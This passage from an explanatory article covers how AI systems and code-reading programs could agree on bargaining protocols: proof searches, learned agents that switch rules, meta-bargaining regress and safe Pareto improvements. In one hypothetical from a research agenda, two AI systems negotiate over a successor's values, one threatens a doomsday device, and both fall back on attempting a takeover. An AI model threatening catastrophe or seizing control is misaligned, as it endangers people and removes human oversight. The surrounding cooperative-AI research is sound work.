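The programs could also calculate a coin toss from the text of both programs. But a developer who submits last, after seeing the other program, could add blank lines until the toss came out in its favor. So the toss should come from a random source that neither developer controls, and should be made only after both have submitted their programs.

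### Searching for proofs at the same level

A proof-based program can accept several outcomes without publishing a list, by trying them in turn. Suppose the first company's program looks for a proof that the other program follows plan A, and follows plan A if it finds one. If it doesn't, it does the same for plan B. If it finds neither proof, it follows neither plan. The second company's program accepts only plan B.

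Both programs accept plan B, but if they search for proofs in ordinary arithmetic, both walk away:

1. The first program turns to plan B only after its search for plan A fails. Proving that it follows plan B therefore requires proving that this search fails.
2. As with PrudentBot's second search, ordinary arithmetic can't prove this without the added assumption that it is consistent. The second program therefore can't prove that the first follows plan B, and it walks away.
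3. The first program can't prove that the second follows plan B either, so it walks away too.

Both programs can solve this by searching for plan B in a stronger system. Call ordinary arithmetic level 1. Each higher level adds the assumption that the level below it is consistent. At level 2, the second program can prove that the first program's search for plan A fails. Löb's theorem also holds at level 2, so both programs find the proofs they need and follow plan B. If only the first program moves its search for plan B to level 2, both still walk away.

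The programs also fail if both accept plans A and B but search for them in opposite orders, with the first program looking for A at level 1 and B at level 2, and the second looking for B and then A. The second program follows plan A only after its level 1 search for plan B fails, and the first program can't prove at level 1 that this search fails. Likewise, the second program can't prove at level 1 that the first program's search for plan A fails. At level 2, each program looks for the plan that the other follows only if the other's level 1 search succeeds, but both level 1 searches have already failed.

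Developers can prevent this by agreeing on a level for each scheme, such as A at level 1, B at level 2 and C at level 3. Each program skips the schemes it doesn't accept. A program that accepts {A, B} and one that accepts {B, C} then both use B. Two programs that both accept A and B use A, so the numbering also breaks ties.

Without a shared numbering, each program could pick a random scheme from its own list at every level. The programs would follow the first scheme that both checked at the same level. With the lists {A, B} and {B, C}, both programs have a one-quarter chance of picking B at each level, so the chance of no match in ten levels is about 6%.

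A published list avoids the problem. Comparing two lists is a short calculation, and its result can be proved in ordinary arithmetic. Both programs can therefore determine which scheme to check, and a single search at level 1 is enough. This saves computing, because a program that limits the length of its proofs would need a larger limit for each further level.

### Learned agents that switch rules

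Agents trained by trial and error usually have no list to read, so they have to work out which scheme a partner is using from its moves. In 2021, Stastny and colleagues used four games to test whether such agents can settle a disagreement.

| Game | How it works | Do players prefer different good outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Each player cooperates or defects every round | No |
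| Coin Game | Red and blue players collect coins on a grid. Any coin earns 1, but a player loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its color | No |
| Repeated B/S game | Each player chooses B or S every round, with the payoffs in the B/S example | Yes |
| Bargaining Coin Game | Two coins appear at a time. The players must collect one of them together, and only the player of the matching color can take the other | Yes |

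In the Bargaining Coin Game, the players earn the most in total by always collecting the joint coin, but one of them gains more from it. A rule based on equality lets the other player take some of the single-player coins as compensation.

The agents used two learning methods. The first, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), takes into account that the opponent is learning too. An ordinary learner changes its strategy to raise its payoff, assuming the opponent's strategy stays the same. LOLA also estimates how the change would affect the opponent's next learning step, and how that step would affect LOLA's own payoff. The method does not specify how to divide the gains.

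The second method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, learns a cooperative strategy and a punishment strategy. It cooperates until it detects defection, then punishes the opponent for a while. The cooperative strategy maximizes a welfare function that the developer chooses. Stastny and colleagues used two such functions, total reward and total reward minus a penalty for inequality.

They compared self-play with cross-play. A score of 0 meant cooperation had broken down, and a score of 1 meant the best possible outcome under at least one of the rules.

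In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the repeated B/S game, some pairs of LOLA agents learned to play B and others learned S, so agents from different pairs often failed to coordinate. Tit-for-tat agents with different rules also failed. They didn't treat the mismatch as defection, but they had no other way to respond to it, so they kept choosing different options. In the Bargaining Coin Game, tit-for-tat agents sometimes wrongly treated a partner's different standard of fairness as defection and punished it.

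Stastny and colleagues then built a "norm-adaptive" version of tit-for-tat, which accepts a set of welfare rules instead of one. The agent starts with one rule from its set. If its partner seems to be following a different welfare rule, the agent draws again from the set, which amounts to list matching by trial and error. It punishes only behavior that it classifies as defection.

In the repeated B/S game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common. The results in the Bargaining Coin Game were less uniform. The table shows the average scores for that game, with one agent's set in the rows and the other's in the columns.

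| | Total only | Equality only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both rules | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Every pair of agents with a rule in common scored at least 0.69. Two agents with no common rule scored only 0.12 in one arrangement, but 0.92 when they swapped places. Lacking a common rule is therefore a serious risk in this game, but it doesn't always lead to failure.

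The agents were small, played simple games and knew each other's payoffs. The researchers supplied the welfare rules and the procedure for switching between them. They also discarded some training runs, such as those in which agents told to maximize the total learned the equal outcome instead. The experiments show that switching can work, but not how often current AI systems would disagree.

### Later tests

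*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) is the closest later test. Some partners in its experiments followed only one convention, while others could adapt to several but not all. The paper compares the situation to two strangers who each speak several languages and try a few to find the best one they share.

Earlier training methods mostly produced agents that adopt the first shared convention they find, even if the partner could have used a better one. ConventionPlay trains an agent with partners that can switch conventions and partners that can't, so it learns to try better conventions before accepting a worse one. Sriraman and colleagues tested it in a matching game, a simulated manufacturing task, and a task where two agents had to meet at the same landmark. When some conventions were worth more than others, it scored 10% to 50% higher than other methods did with adaptable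 partners, and up to 5% lower with fixed ones.

The loss with fixed partners came from time spent trying alternatives. In the matching game, ConventionPlay took three to six steps to accept a fixed partner's poor convention, while most other methods took one to three. In the manufacturing task, other agents sometimes got stuck because each waited for the other to commit. The two players always received the same reward, so these experiments don't test disagreements over who should gain more.

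*FAIRGAME* (2025) tested several language models in a repeated game with that kind of disagreement, similar to B/S. By the end, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly, while Llama 3.1 405B was still largely uncoordinated.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, paired four older Llama and Qwen models with one another in a game that rewarded both players for choosing the same option. The first player earned more from "Opera" and the second from "Football". When the models answered without reasoning first, 11 of the 12 pairings settled mostly or entirely on Opera, whichever model played which role. The prompt listed Opera first, so the models may have been following that order rather than deferring to the first player. Either way, they coordinated without an explicit rule for dividing the gains.

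### Choosing and ordering the list

A flexible agent can cooperate with more partners, but it ends up on the terms of a rigid one. In the B/S example, a developer that accepts both schemes will use whichever one its partner accepts if the partner accepts only one. The partner therefore has a reason to remove the scheme it likes less from its own list. Stastny and colleagues argue that this tradeoff is unavoidable when reasonable rules conflict, because whatever makes an agent cooperate with more partners also gives those partners a way to exploit it.

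Being rigid is also risky, as the next table shows. The table gives the payoffs in the B/S example, assuming a fair shared coin toss decides between B and S when both developers accept both.

| | Second accepts only S | Second accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| First accepts only B | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| First accepts both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If the partner accepts both schemes, the first developer's payoff falls from 4 to 3 when it switches from accepting one scheme to accepting both. Stastny and colleagues write that accepting a set of rules instead of only one of them leaves neither player worse off, but this holds only when the partner accepts a single scheme.

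Suppose the first developer thinks the second will accept both schemes with probability r and will otherwise accept only S. The first developer's expected payoff is 4r if it insists on B and 3r + 2(1 − r) = 2 + r if it accepts both. Insisting is better only if r is above 2/3. The second developer's threshold is also 2/3. A developer that knows little about its partners should therefore usually accept both.

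*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament in which several learning methods played Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. SHAPER and M-FOS learned to drive straight on. They did badly against opponents that also refused to swerve, and scored 0.03 and 0 on a scale where the best method scored 1. A simple learner that adapts to its opponent scored 0.87.

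A designer can sort candidate schemes by how they affect payoffs. The program can accept all schemes that give every party the same payoffs, such as two equally safe versions of FairBot. Adding them doesn't weaken the principal's bargaining position, though the developer has to build and test each one. The designer should leave out any scheme that is worth less to the principal than the fallback. In the joint project, where the fallback pays 1, the program should reject a plan that pays 0.8, while a plan that pays 2 is worth accepting.

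Every scheme on the list also has to be safe on its own. A cheat can force a match on the weakest scheme by publishing a list that contains only that scheme, so one exploitable entry makes the whole program exploitable.

The order of the list matters only if the tie-break uses it. Under an alphabetical rule or a shared coin toss, a developer gains nothing by putting its favorite first. If the agents instead redraw at random until they match, as the norm-adaptive agents do, the probability they give each scheme matters rather than the order. If the first agent draws B 90% of the time and the second draws B and S equally often, they settle on B 90% of the time. If the second agent instead draws S 90% of the time, they are equally likely to settle on B or S, but they need 5.6 draws on average to match, compared with two if both use even odds. A developer therefore gains from favoring its own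 scheme only if the other developer doesn't do the same.

In repeated play, a program can also try its preferred scheme for a few rounds before it accepts the partner's. Suppose the first developer's program uses only B for the first 5 of 50 rounds. Against a partner that never leaves S, it loses 10 out of a possible 100. If the partner switches to B after those 5 rounds, the program earns 180 instead of 100. But if both programs keep to their own schemes for 5 rounds and then switch at the same time, they still don't match. Each program should therefore vary how long it waits before switching.

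## Bargaining over the protocol, and the regress this starts

Two programs that both accept schemes B and S still need the same tie-break, and their developers disagree about it because one prefers B and the other prefers S. They could use a meta-protocol to choose the tie-break, but they would then have to agree on the meta-protocol, and each candidate may again favor one of them. Any procedure for choosing the meta-protocol raises the same problem, which creates a regress.

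### The same conflict one level up

Suppose each developer picks a rule for choosing between B and S instead of arguing about them. The utilitarian rule selects B, the egalitarian rule selects S, and the Nash rule selects a fair coin toss that both developers can see. Each developer then adopts whatever its own rule selects.

| | Second uses utilitarian rule | Second uses Nash rule | Second uses egalitarian rule |
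|---|---|---|---|
| First uses utilitarian rule | 4, 1 | 2, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| First uses Nash rule | 2, 0.5 | 3, 1.5 | 1, 1 |
| First uses egalitarian rule | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If only one developer follows the coin, their schemes match half the time. Both developers choosing the same rule is an equilibrium, whichever rule it is, but the first developer likes the utilitarian rule best and the egalitarian rule least, and the second has the opposite order. Without the Nash rule, the payoffs for choosing a rule are exactly those in the original B/S table.

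A third level doesn't help either. If the developers let a panel choose the rule, and both know that the panel cares most about equality, then proposing the panel amounts to proposing S. Developers value a procedure for the scheme it leads to, so if both can foresee that scheme, they rank procedures the way they rank schemes. The formal framework of Stastny and colleagues can represent disagreement at this level, because it includes higher-order norms, which specify how an agent switches between norms, and two agents can hold different ones.

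### Why greater intelligence may not help

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that leaving the problem to future systems that reason better than people do may fail, because there are "incompatibility problems all the way down". Intelligence helps a system find efficient outcomes, but it does not necessarily help the system choose which one to insist on when several are reasonable. In the Center's example, making Kennedy and Khrushchev superintelligent would not have guaranteed a peaceful end to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

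The Center imagines two systems dividing a territory. One makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and war follows if the other refuses. Refusing looks foolish once the offer has been made, but a system known to refuse unfair offers is harder to exploit. Training could commit a system to refusing such offers, for example by having it imitate people who do. If the two systems have different standards of fairness, they can go to war even though neither has made an error in reasoning.

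Separately trained systems might also start from different beliefs, whereas the standard theory of games with private information assumes that the players begin with the same probabilities about each other's secrets, and that they all know this. For example, one system might make a threat it means to carry out while the other takes it for a bluff. More experience may not correct the mistake, because several different models of an opponent can fit the same behavior.

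Evidence from people gives the argument some support. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The Center cites 2005 work by Henrich and colleagues, in which average offers ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies, compared with 42% to 48% among Western university students. Most studies found less cooperation between cultures than within them, but the Center treats this as weak evidence because distrust of strangers could have the same effect. The argument establishes that intelligence doesn't guarantee agreement, but it doesn't include an estimate of how often intelligent systems would fail to agree.

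### Letting the players propose rules

Economists call the choice between bargaining rules meta-bargaining. Van Damme turned it into a game in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986). Each player proposes a rule, and the game proceeds in stages:

1. Each player demands the payoff that its own rule gives it.
2. If some outcome meets both demands, the players get what they demanded.
3. If not, the game removes every outcome that gives a player more than it demanded. The players apply their rules to what is left and make new demands.

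Van Damme proved that only the Nash rule is an equilibrium of this game for every bargaining problem.

The reduced B/S example illustrates why. In it, the developers exclude B on its own and keep S, the fair coin and mixtures of the two. The Nash rule gives the first developer 3 and the second 1.5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them 2.57 and 1.71. Suppose the first developer proposes the Nash rule and the second proposes Kalai–Smorodinsky. The first then demands 3 and the second demands 1.71. No outcome provides both, so the game removes the outcomes that give the second developer more than 1.71.

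The Nash rule's choice stays the same, because removing unchosen options never affects it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on the most that each player could get, and for the second developer this has just fallen from 2 to 1.71. The second developer's demand therefore drops to 1.60, then to 1.55 and 1.52, and approaches 1.5, which is what the Nash rule would have given it. No other proposal could get it more, because the first developer keeps demanding 3 as long as the second demands at least 1.5.

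Van Damme's result depends on which rules the players may propose. Each rule must be efficient, treat the players alike, not depend on the units of their payoffs, and never penalize a player because its opponent has become more averse to risk. The condition on units excludes the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, which clash in the B/S example. The condition that players be treated alike excludes a rule such as "the second developer gets as much as possible". Under that rule, the second developer would demand 2 at every stage, no matter which outcomes had been removed.

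*A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) presents a different game that allows every bargaining rule and any number of players, and it also leads to the Nash rule. This result therefore doesn't depend on restricting proposals, but the developers still have to agree to play Trockel's game.

### Different games, different winners

Which rule is favored depends on the game. In 1988 the economist Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's game, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule replaced the Nash rule, as *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) explains. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies Chun's game again so that only the egalitarian rule is always an equilibrium. The table shows what each game would lead to in the reduced B/S example.

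| Game | Rule that prevails | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Damme's | Nash | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chun's | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2.57 | 1.71 |
| Modified version of Chun's | Egalitarian | 2 | 2 |

The first developer prefers van Damme's game and the second prefers the last one, so they have to bargain over which game to play. Technical quality doesn't settle this. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) pointed out that van Damme's game can produce inefficient outcomes, but repaired it without changing the winner.

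*Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) describes how ordinary negotiating procedures differ in the same way. If two players take turns making offers and lose very little from delay, they end up close to the Nash outcome. A procedure that Moulin published in 1984 leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome instead. Each player bids a number between 0 and 1, and the higher bidder makes a proposal. If the other player refuses, they get to make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer with a probability equal to the winning bid; otherwise both get nothing.

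A high bid wins the right to propose but makes refusal more attractive. In the reduced example, both developers bid 6/7. Refusing is then worth 6/7 of the most each developer could get, or 2.57 for the first and 1.71 for the second. The winning bidder has to offer the other developer that much.

A single setting can change which developer does better. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) analyzes a procedure that gives the Nash outcome if players can't revise their claims and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome if they can always do so. An engineer who chooses the number of revisions to improve speed might reduce one developer's payoff by 0.43 and raise the other's by 0.21.

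*A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) instead raises the disagreement point in steps until it reaches an efficient outcome. One way is to guarantee each developer the smaller of the two payoffs that the rules select for it. In the full B/S example, the utilitarian rule selects payoffs of 4 and 1 and the egalitarian rule selects 2 and 2, so the first guarantee is 2 and 1. The egalitarian rule measures gains from that new point and selects 2.67 and 1.67. The utilitarian rule does not depend on the disagreement point, so it selects 4 and 1 again. The first developer's guarantee rises to 2.67, then to 3.11, and approaches 4. The two rules end in agreement, but only because the egalitarian outcome moves all the way to the utilitarian one.

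Meta-bargaining theory therefore assumes a meta-protocol rather than supplying one. A developer can use the theory to choose which rule to propose only once both sides have accepted a particular game. The theory also assumes that somebody enforces the result. Serrano quotes John Nash's remark that bargaining needs "a sort of umpire" to hold players to their demands. Programs that read each other's code could do without the umpire, but only if both contain the code for the same game.

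### Drawing orderings at random

Programs that look for a shared scheme at successive proof levels have to go through the schemes in the same order. One proposal lets them find that order by chance:

1. Each developer compiles a set of orderings that the other might also think of, such as alphabetical order or order of publication.
2. Each program draws an ordering from its set and tries to prove, at level 1, that both programs will use it. If this fails, it draws again from the full set and tries at level 2, and so on.
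3. Once the programs have matched on an ordering at some level n, they try its first scheme at level n + 1, its second at level n + 2, and so on. Each program skips the schemes it doesn't accept.

If the two sets contain a and b orderings and share k of them, even draws match with probability k/ab at each level. The chance of no match after n levels is

(1 − k/ab)ⁿ.

If each set has three orderings and the sets share one, the chance that the programs still haven't picked the same ordering is 31% after ten levels and 3% after thirty. If they share all three, it is under 2% after ten. If they share none, it stays at 100% however many levels the programs try, because the method can only find an overlap that already exists.

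The developers also have a reason to bias the draws. Suppose both programs accept B and S, so the ordering decides which they use. Each developer can draw the two orderings with equal probability, or give 90% probability to the one that starts with its favorite. The table gives the expected payoffs if the programs give up after ten levels.

| | Second draws evenly | Second favors S |
|---|---|---|
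| First draws evenly | 3.00, 1.50 | 2.20, 1.90 |
| First favors B | 3.80, 1.10 | 2.59, 1.29 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both developers favor their own schemes, they fail to match 14% of the time and each gets less than if both had drawn evenly. Adding levels would reduce the failures but lengthen the proof searches. A developer could go further and drop the other's favorite ordering from its set. If both did that, the sets would no longer overlap and each would get 0.

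### What can stop the regress

The regress ends when the developers reach a choice on which their interests don't conflict, or when a choice is settled by something other than their agreement.

**Shared randomness** works best in symmetric problems. Stastny and colleagues note that every impartial welfare rule then recommends a fair coin toss, such as the one between plans A and B in the joint project. The companies still have to agree on which plan heads stands for, but this is a pure coordination problem because neither choice favors anyone.

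In the B/S example, the developers can still argue about the odds. Suppose the first wants a 60% chance of B and the second wants 40%. The first proposal would give them 3.2 and 1.4, and the second would give them 2.8 and 1.6. The choice between these proposals changes their payoffs by only 0.4 and 0.2, whereas the original choice between B and S changed them by 2 and 1. A common random number also reduces the loss if they fail to agree. If each developer uses B whenever the number falls below its own cut-off of 0.6 or 0.4, their choices match 80% of the time and they get 2.4 and 1.2 on average, whereas a mismatch between B and S would give them nothing.

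**Moving first** settles the choice of protocol without an agreement, since the follower does better by matching. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects this to work when one developer is clearly ahead. In a close race, each may lock in its choice before seeing the other's, and the two choices may not match. The developers can't easily agree on who goes first either. Going first gives the first developer 4 instead of 2 and the second developer 2 instead of 1, so deciding who goes first is also the B/S game.

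Splitting the decision can reduce the leader's advantage. In one procedure from the laboratory experiment *Two Person Bargaining Mechanisms*, one person shortlisted three of five options and the other picked from the shortlist. If two people rank the options in exactly opposite orders, the first should shortlist their top three and the second will pick the middle option, whichever of them goes first. This procedure was highly efficient, more so than one in which both people vetoed options at the same time, but the first mover seemed to gain an advantage as people became more experienced.

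Developers could apply it to five lotteries in which the chance of B is 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%, and would end up with the fair coin. But whoever writes the menu has a lot of power over the result. If the chances were 100%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 0%, the middle option would be 80%, which would give the developers payoffs of 3.6 and 1.2.

A focal procedure ends the regress because nobody has to negotiate over it. Developers are more likely to settle on one if they can't easily see whom it favors, since even small differences in payoff weakened focal points in experiments by Crawford and colleagues.

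**Reasoned agreement on axioms** could need less common ground than one might expect. If both developers accept that payoff units shouldn't matter, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules remain candidates, and in the full B/S example both rules pick the fair coin. But a second developer that hoped for S gets 1.5 instead of 2 if it accepts the axiom, so it has a motive to find it unconvincing. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate together about such axioms. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this might work but sees no guarantee that training will favor agents that reason this way.

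Practical arguments can also support different bargaining rules. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which bargaining norm a society could sustain most easily when people can break norms at a cost. The answer depends on the assumptions about technology, and can be the Nash rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, an equal split of the money or another rule.

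**Not knowing who will gain** can remove the conflict. Suppose the developers know the B/S payoffs but not which of them will be in the first developer's position, the better one under B. If each has an even chance, B is worth 2.5 to both and S is worth 2, so both want B. More generally, B is worth 1 + 3t to a developer with a chance t of being in the better position, which is more than 2 if t is above 1/3. So they agree on B as long as neither is more than two-thirds sure of getting the better position.

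Not knowing the full range of possible deals can help too. The Center quotes the political scientist Oran Young, who argued in 1989 that negotiators who know exactly which deals are efficient use tactics to get the one they prefer. Those who don't know have to explore the options together and are less likely to end in stalemate, although they may settle for a deal that is worse for both than another they could have reached. This ignorance fades as developers test their systems and learn how much each scheme would benefit them, which is one argument for agreeing on a scheme early.

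## Limiting the loss when no protocol is agreed

In the B/S example, two developers who can't agree on a protocol may each ship their favorite scheme and get 0. Either would do better by accepting the other's scheme, which would give the first developer 2 or the second 1. Several designs avoid at least this part of the loss without deciding which scheme is fair.

### Accepting deals that don't reward the other side

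*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes that a program pick a deal it considers fair, by whatever standard its developer prefers, and accept any deal that gives the other side no more than that one would. The program may end up with less than its fair share, but the other side doesn't gain from that.

Suppose two companies can agree on payoffs of (2, 3) or (3, 2), and get (0, 0) if they fail to agree. They can also randomize among the three outcomes. The first company considers (3, 2) fair, so it accepts deals that give the second up to 2. The second considers (2, 3) fair, so it accepts deals that give the first up to 2. The best deal they both accept is (2, 2) on average. They can reach it with a shared random draw that selects (2, 3) and (3, 2) 40% of the time each, and no deal the other 20%.

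A fair coin would give each company 2.5 without losing a fifth of the gains, but a program that always splits the difference gives its partner a reason to exaggerate what it deserves. Under Yudkowsky's rule, exaggerating gains nothing because each company's payoff depends on what the other thinks it deserves. Some waste is hard to avoid. Stuart Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining solution can be efficient and also give the parties no reason to lie about their payoffs.

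In this basic form, the rule doesn't reward moderation either. If the first company lowered its claim to (2.5, 2.5), the result would be (2, 2.5), and only the second company would gain. Yudkowsky therefore has each program offer the other side slightly less as its own payoff falls. Suppose each program lowers its limit on the other side's payoff by 0.1 for every 1 that its own payoff falls short of what it considers fair. With the original claims, each company now gets 1.89. If the first lowers its claim to (2.5, 2.5), it gets 1.94 and the second gets 2.44. The first company now gains slightly by moderating its claim, but companies that honestly disagree lose slightly more than under the basic rule.

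In the B/S example, suppose the first developer considers B fair and accepts only deals that give the second at most 1, while the second considers S fair and accepts only deals that give the first at most 2. They settle at (2, 1), so each gets what it would have got by accepting the deal the other considers fair. A shared draw that selects B, S or no deal with equal probability gives the same expected payoffs, since (4 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2 and (1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1.

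### Turning the rule into a program

Proof-based programs known as modal bargaining agents can carry out the basic rule. For the two companies, each program looks like this:

```
deals = [(3, 2), (2, 3), (2, 2)]    # same order in both programs

play(other):
    for each deal, numbered n = 1, 2, 3:
        if deal gives other more than my fair deal does:
            skip it
        if I can prove at level n that other plays its part in deal:
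            return my part in deal
    return the move for no deal
```

The second program skips (3, 2), so the first finds no proof at level 1. The first program skips (2, 3), so the second finds no proof at level 2. At level 3 both programs look for a proof about (2, 2), and by Löb's theorem both find one. The rising levels let each program prove that the earlier searches failed.

The list contains every feasible combination of the payoffs in the two efficient deals, where each company gets either 2 or 3. Better deals have to come before worse ones, because if (2, 2) came first, the programs would stop there even when both developers considered (3, 2) fair.

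The programs work less well when the developers are generous than when they are greedy. Suppose the first developer considers (2, 3) fair and the second considers (3, 2) fair. Both programs then accept both efficient deals and take whichever comes first on the list, so the developers again have a reason to argue about the order.

### Responding to a take-it-or-leave-it offer

The programs can settle at (2, 2) only if they can construct a deal between their two claims. When a system can only accept or refuse an offer, *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) suggests accepting an unfair one with a probability just low enough that the other side gains nothing by making it.

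Suppose a system considers 10 each fair, but the other side offers it 4 and keeps 15. Both get 0 if the system refuses. If it accepts with probability p, the other side expects 15p, which is less than the 10 it would get from the fair split when p is below 2/3. The system should therefore accept with probability just under 2/3, for an expected payoff of just under 2.67 instead of the 0 it would get by always refusing. Always accepting would encourage more offers like this one.

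The calculation has to include the other side's payoff when the system refuses. If that payoff is d instead of 0, the limit on p is (10 − d)/(15 − d). With d = 5, the system should accept less than half the time.

This rule can also discourage a developer from committing first. Suppose the first developer ships B and can't change it, while the second considers S fair. The first would get 2 from S and gets 4 if the second adopts B, so the second adopts B with probability just under 1/2. The first then expects just under 2, less than it would have got by agreeing on S. The second expects only about 0.5, half of what it would get by always adopting B. It therefore gains from the rule only if the first developer can foresee it, for example by reading the second's code before committing.

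In an ultimatum game over $10, Yudkowsky's formula accepts an offer of q dollars, where q is below 5, with probability

(5/(10 − q))^1.01.

The exponent makes the proposer's expected gain fall slightly as the offer gets worse. The table compares the formula with how often people accepted such offers in an experiment that Yudkowsky cites.

| Offer | Formula accepts | Proposer's expected gain | People accept | Proposer's expected gain |
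|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish low offers much more than the formula prescribes, and Yudkowsky notes that this may be sensible if some responders are soft. Under the formula, a proposer who offers $3 instead of $5 loses less than two cents on average. If just over 1% of responders accepted $3 offers 90% of the time, offering $3 to everyone would be profitable. A designer who expects some partners to be soft therefore needs a steeper penalty, which loses more when the two sides honestly disagree. Yudkowsky presents the rule as an informal suggestion, not a result derived from a theory of rational choice.

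### Safe Pareto improvements

Each program still needs its own idea of a fair deal to use Yudkowsky's rule. In 2022 Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, which don't require one. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how all parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war.

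An ordinary agreement is harder to reach because each side compares it with what it expects to happen otherwise. In the B/S example, each developer may expect the other to give way. The first would then expect a payoff of 4, and the second a payoff of 2. No deal gives both that much, so both reject every compromise, even if they are about to get 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that the parties may lie about what they expect. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this dispute by making every possible outcome at least as good as before.

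Sauerberg and Oesterheld use token games, in which players commit in advance to real actions and payments for each combination of symbolic moves, then choose their moves. Their example is a version of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The table omits this option, which the second driver would never choose because swerving always gives a higher payoff.

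| | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player's token is "dare" and the second's is "swerve", the second driver concedes and the first gives it 3 out of the 8. If both tokens are "dare", a random draw determines whether both drivers actually dare, with probability 5/12, or both swerve, with probability 7/12. Every payoff in the token game is halfway between the original payoff and 5. This leaves the players' reasons for choosing one move over another unchanged, so they should choose tokens as they would have chosen real moves.

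This method does much less for the B/S example. B and S are both efficient, so without payments neither developer's payoff from them can change. A rescaling that leaves two of a player's payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, so no improvement is possible. With payments, the developers could raise the first developer's payoffs from 4, 2 and 0 to 4, 3 and 2. When both tokens are S, for example, they would adopt B and the first would pay the second 1, leaving the first with 3 and the second with 2. But the second developer's payoffs would stay at 1, 2 and 0, so it would gain nothing by signing.

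Bringing in an outsider makes improvements possible in almost any game that isn't purely a contest over a fixed total. The players sell the outsider a contract whose value depends on the tokens they choose. In tests on randomly generated games, token games with payments produced larger and more frequent improvements than earlier methods.

Protocol designers can use the same reasoning to compare sets of rules. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) shows that someone choosing between two games can sometimes know that one will have a better outcome without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach in either.

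### Renegotiation programs and their payoff floor

Programs that read each other's code can bargain as they normally would and renegotiate only if that fails. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, call these renegotiation programs. Each one contains a default, which is the program its developer would otherwise have used. It works as follows:

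1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default.
2. It works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. Each program names an outcome that is at least as good for both. If they name the same one, they play it. Otherwise, they do what their defaults would have done.

In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives an extreme example in which two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. If they instead use renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but both switch to attempting a takeover without the device when the demands clash. This is not a fair settlement, but both prefer it to the doomsday device.

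The third step can fail because there are usually many possible improvements. If the B/S defaults clash, the first program might name B and the second S, which leaves both developers with 0. This is the selection problem, and it restarts the regress of bargaining over protocols. DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce the problem by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's code. A shared selection rule then picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. They argue that developers have no reason to fight over this rule, because a developer who dislikes it can compensate by changing its program's set.

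The sets still have to overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each developer is willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee a payoff floor. A developer's floor is the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the B/S example, the efficient outcomes are B, S and the lotteries between them. The first developer's lowest payoff is 2, under S, and the second's is 1, under B. The floor is therefore (2, 1), which is feasible, as seen in the equal three-way draw.

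Suppose the two programs would otherwise end at (0, 0). The argument for the floor is as follows:

1. The first developer adds every deal that gives the second exactly 1 and itself between 2 and 4.
2. None of these deals gives the second developer more than it would get by giving in to B. The second therefore has no reason to respond by bargaining harder.
3. If the second program accepts none of the new deals, nothing changes. If it accepts one, both developers get more than 0. The first developer therefore loses nothing by adding them.
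4. By the same reasoning, the second developer adds every deal that gives the first exactly 2 and itself between 1 and 2.
5. Both sets now contain (2, 1), so the programs no longer end at (0, 0).

The sets have to depend on the other program because adding a deal can otherwise leave the developer who adds it worse off. Against a partner that would have settled for (3, 0.9), adding (2, 1) might lead the selection rule to choose (2, 1) instead, which reduces the first developer's payoff from 3 to 2.

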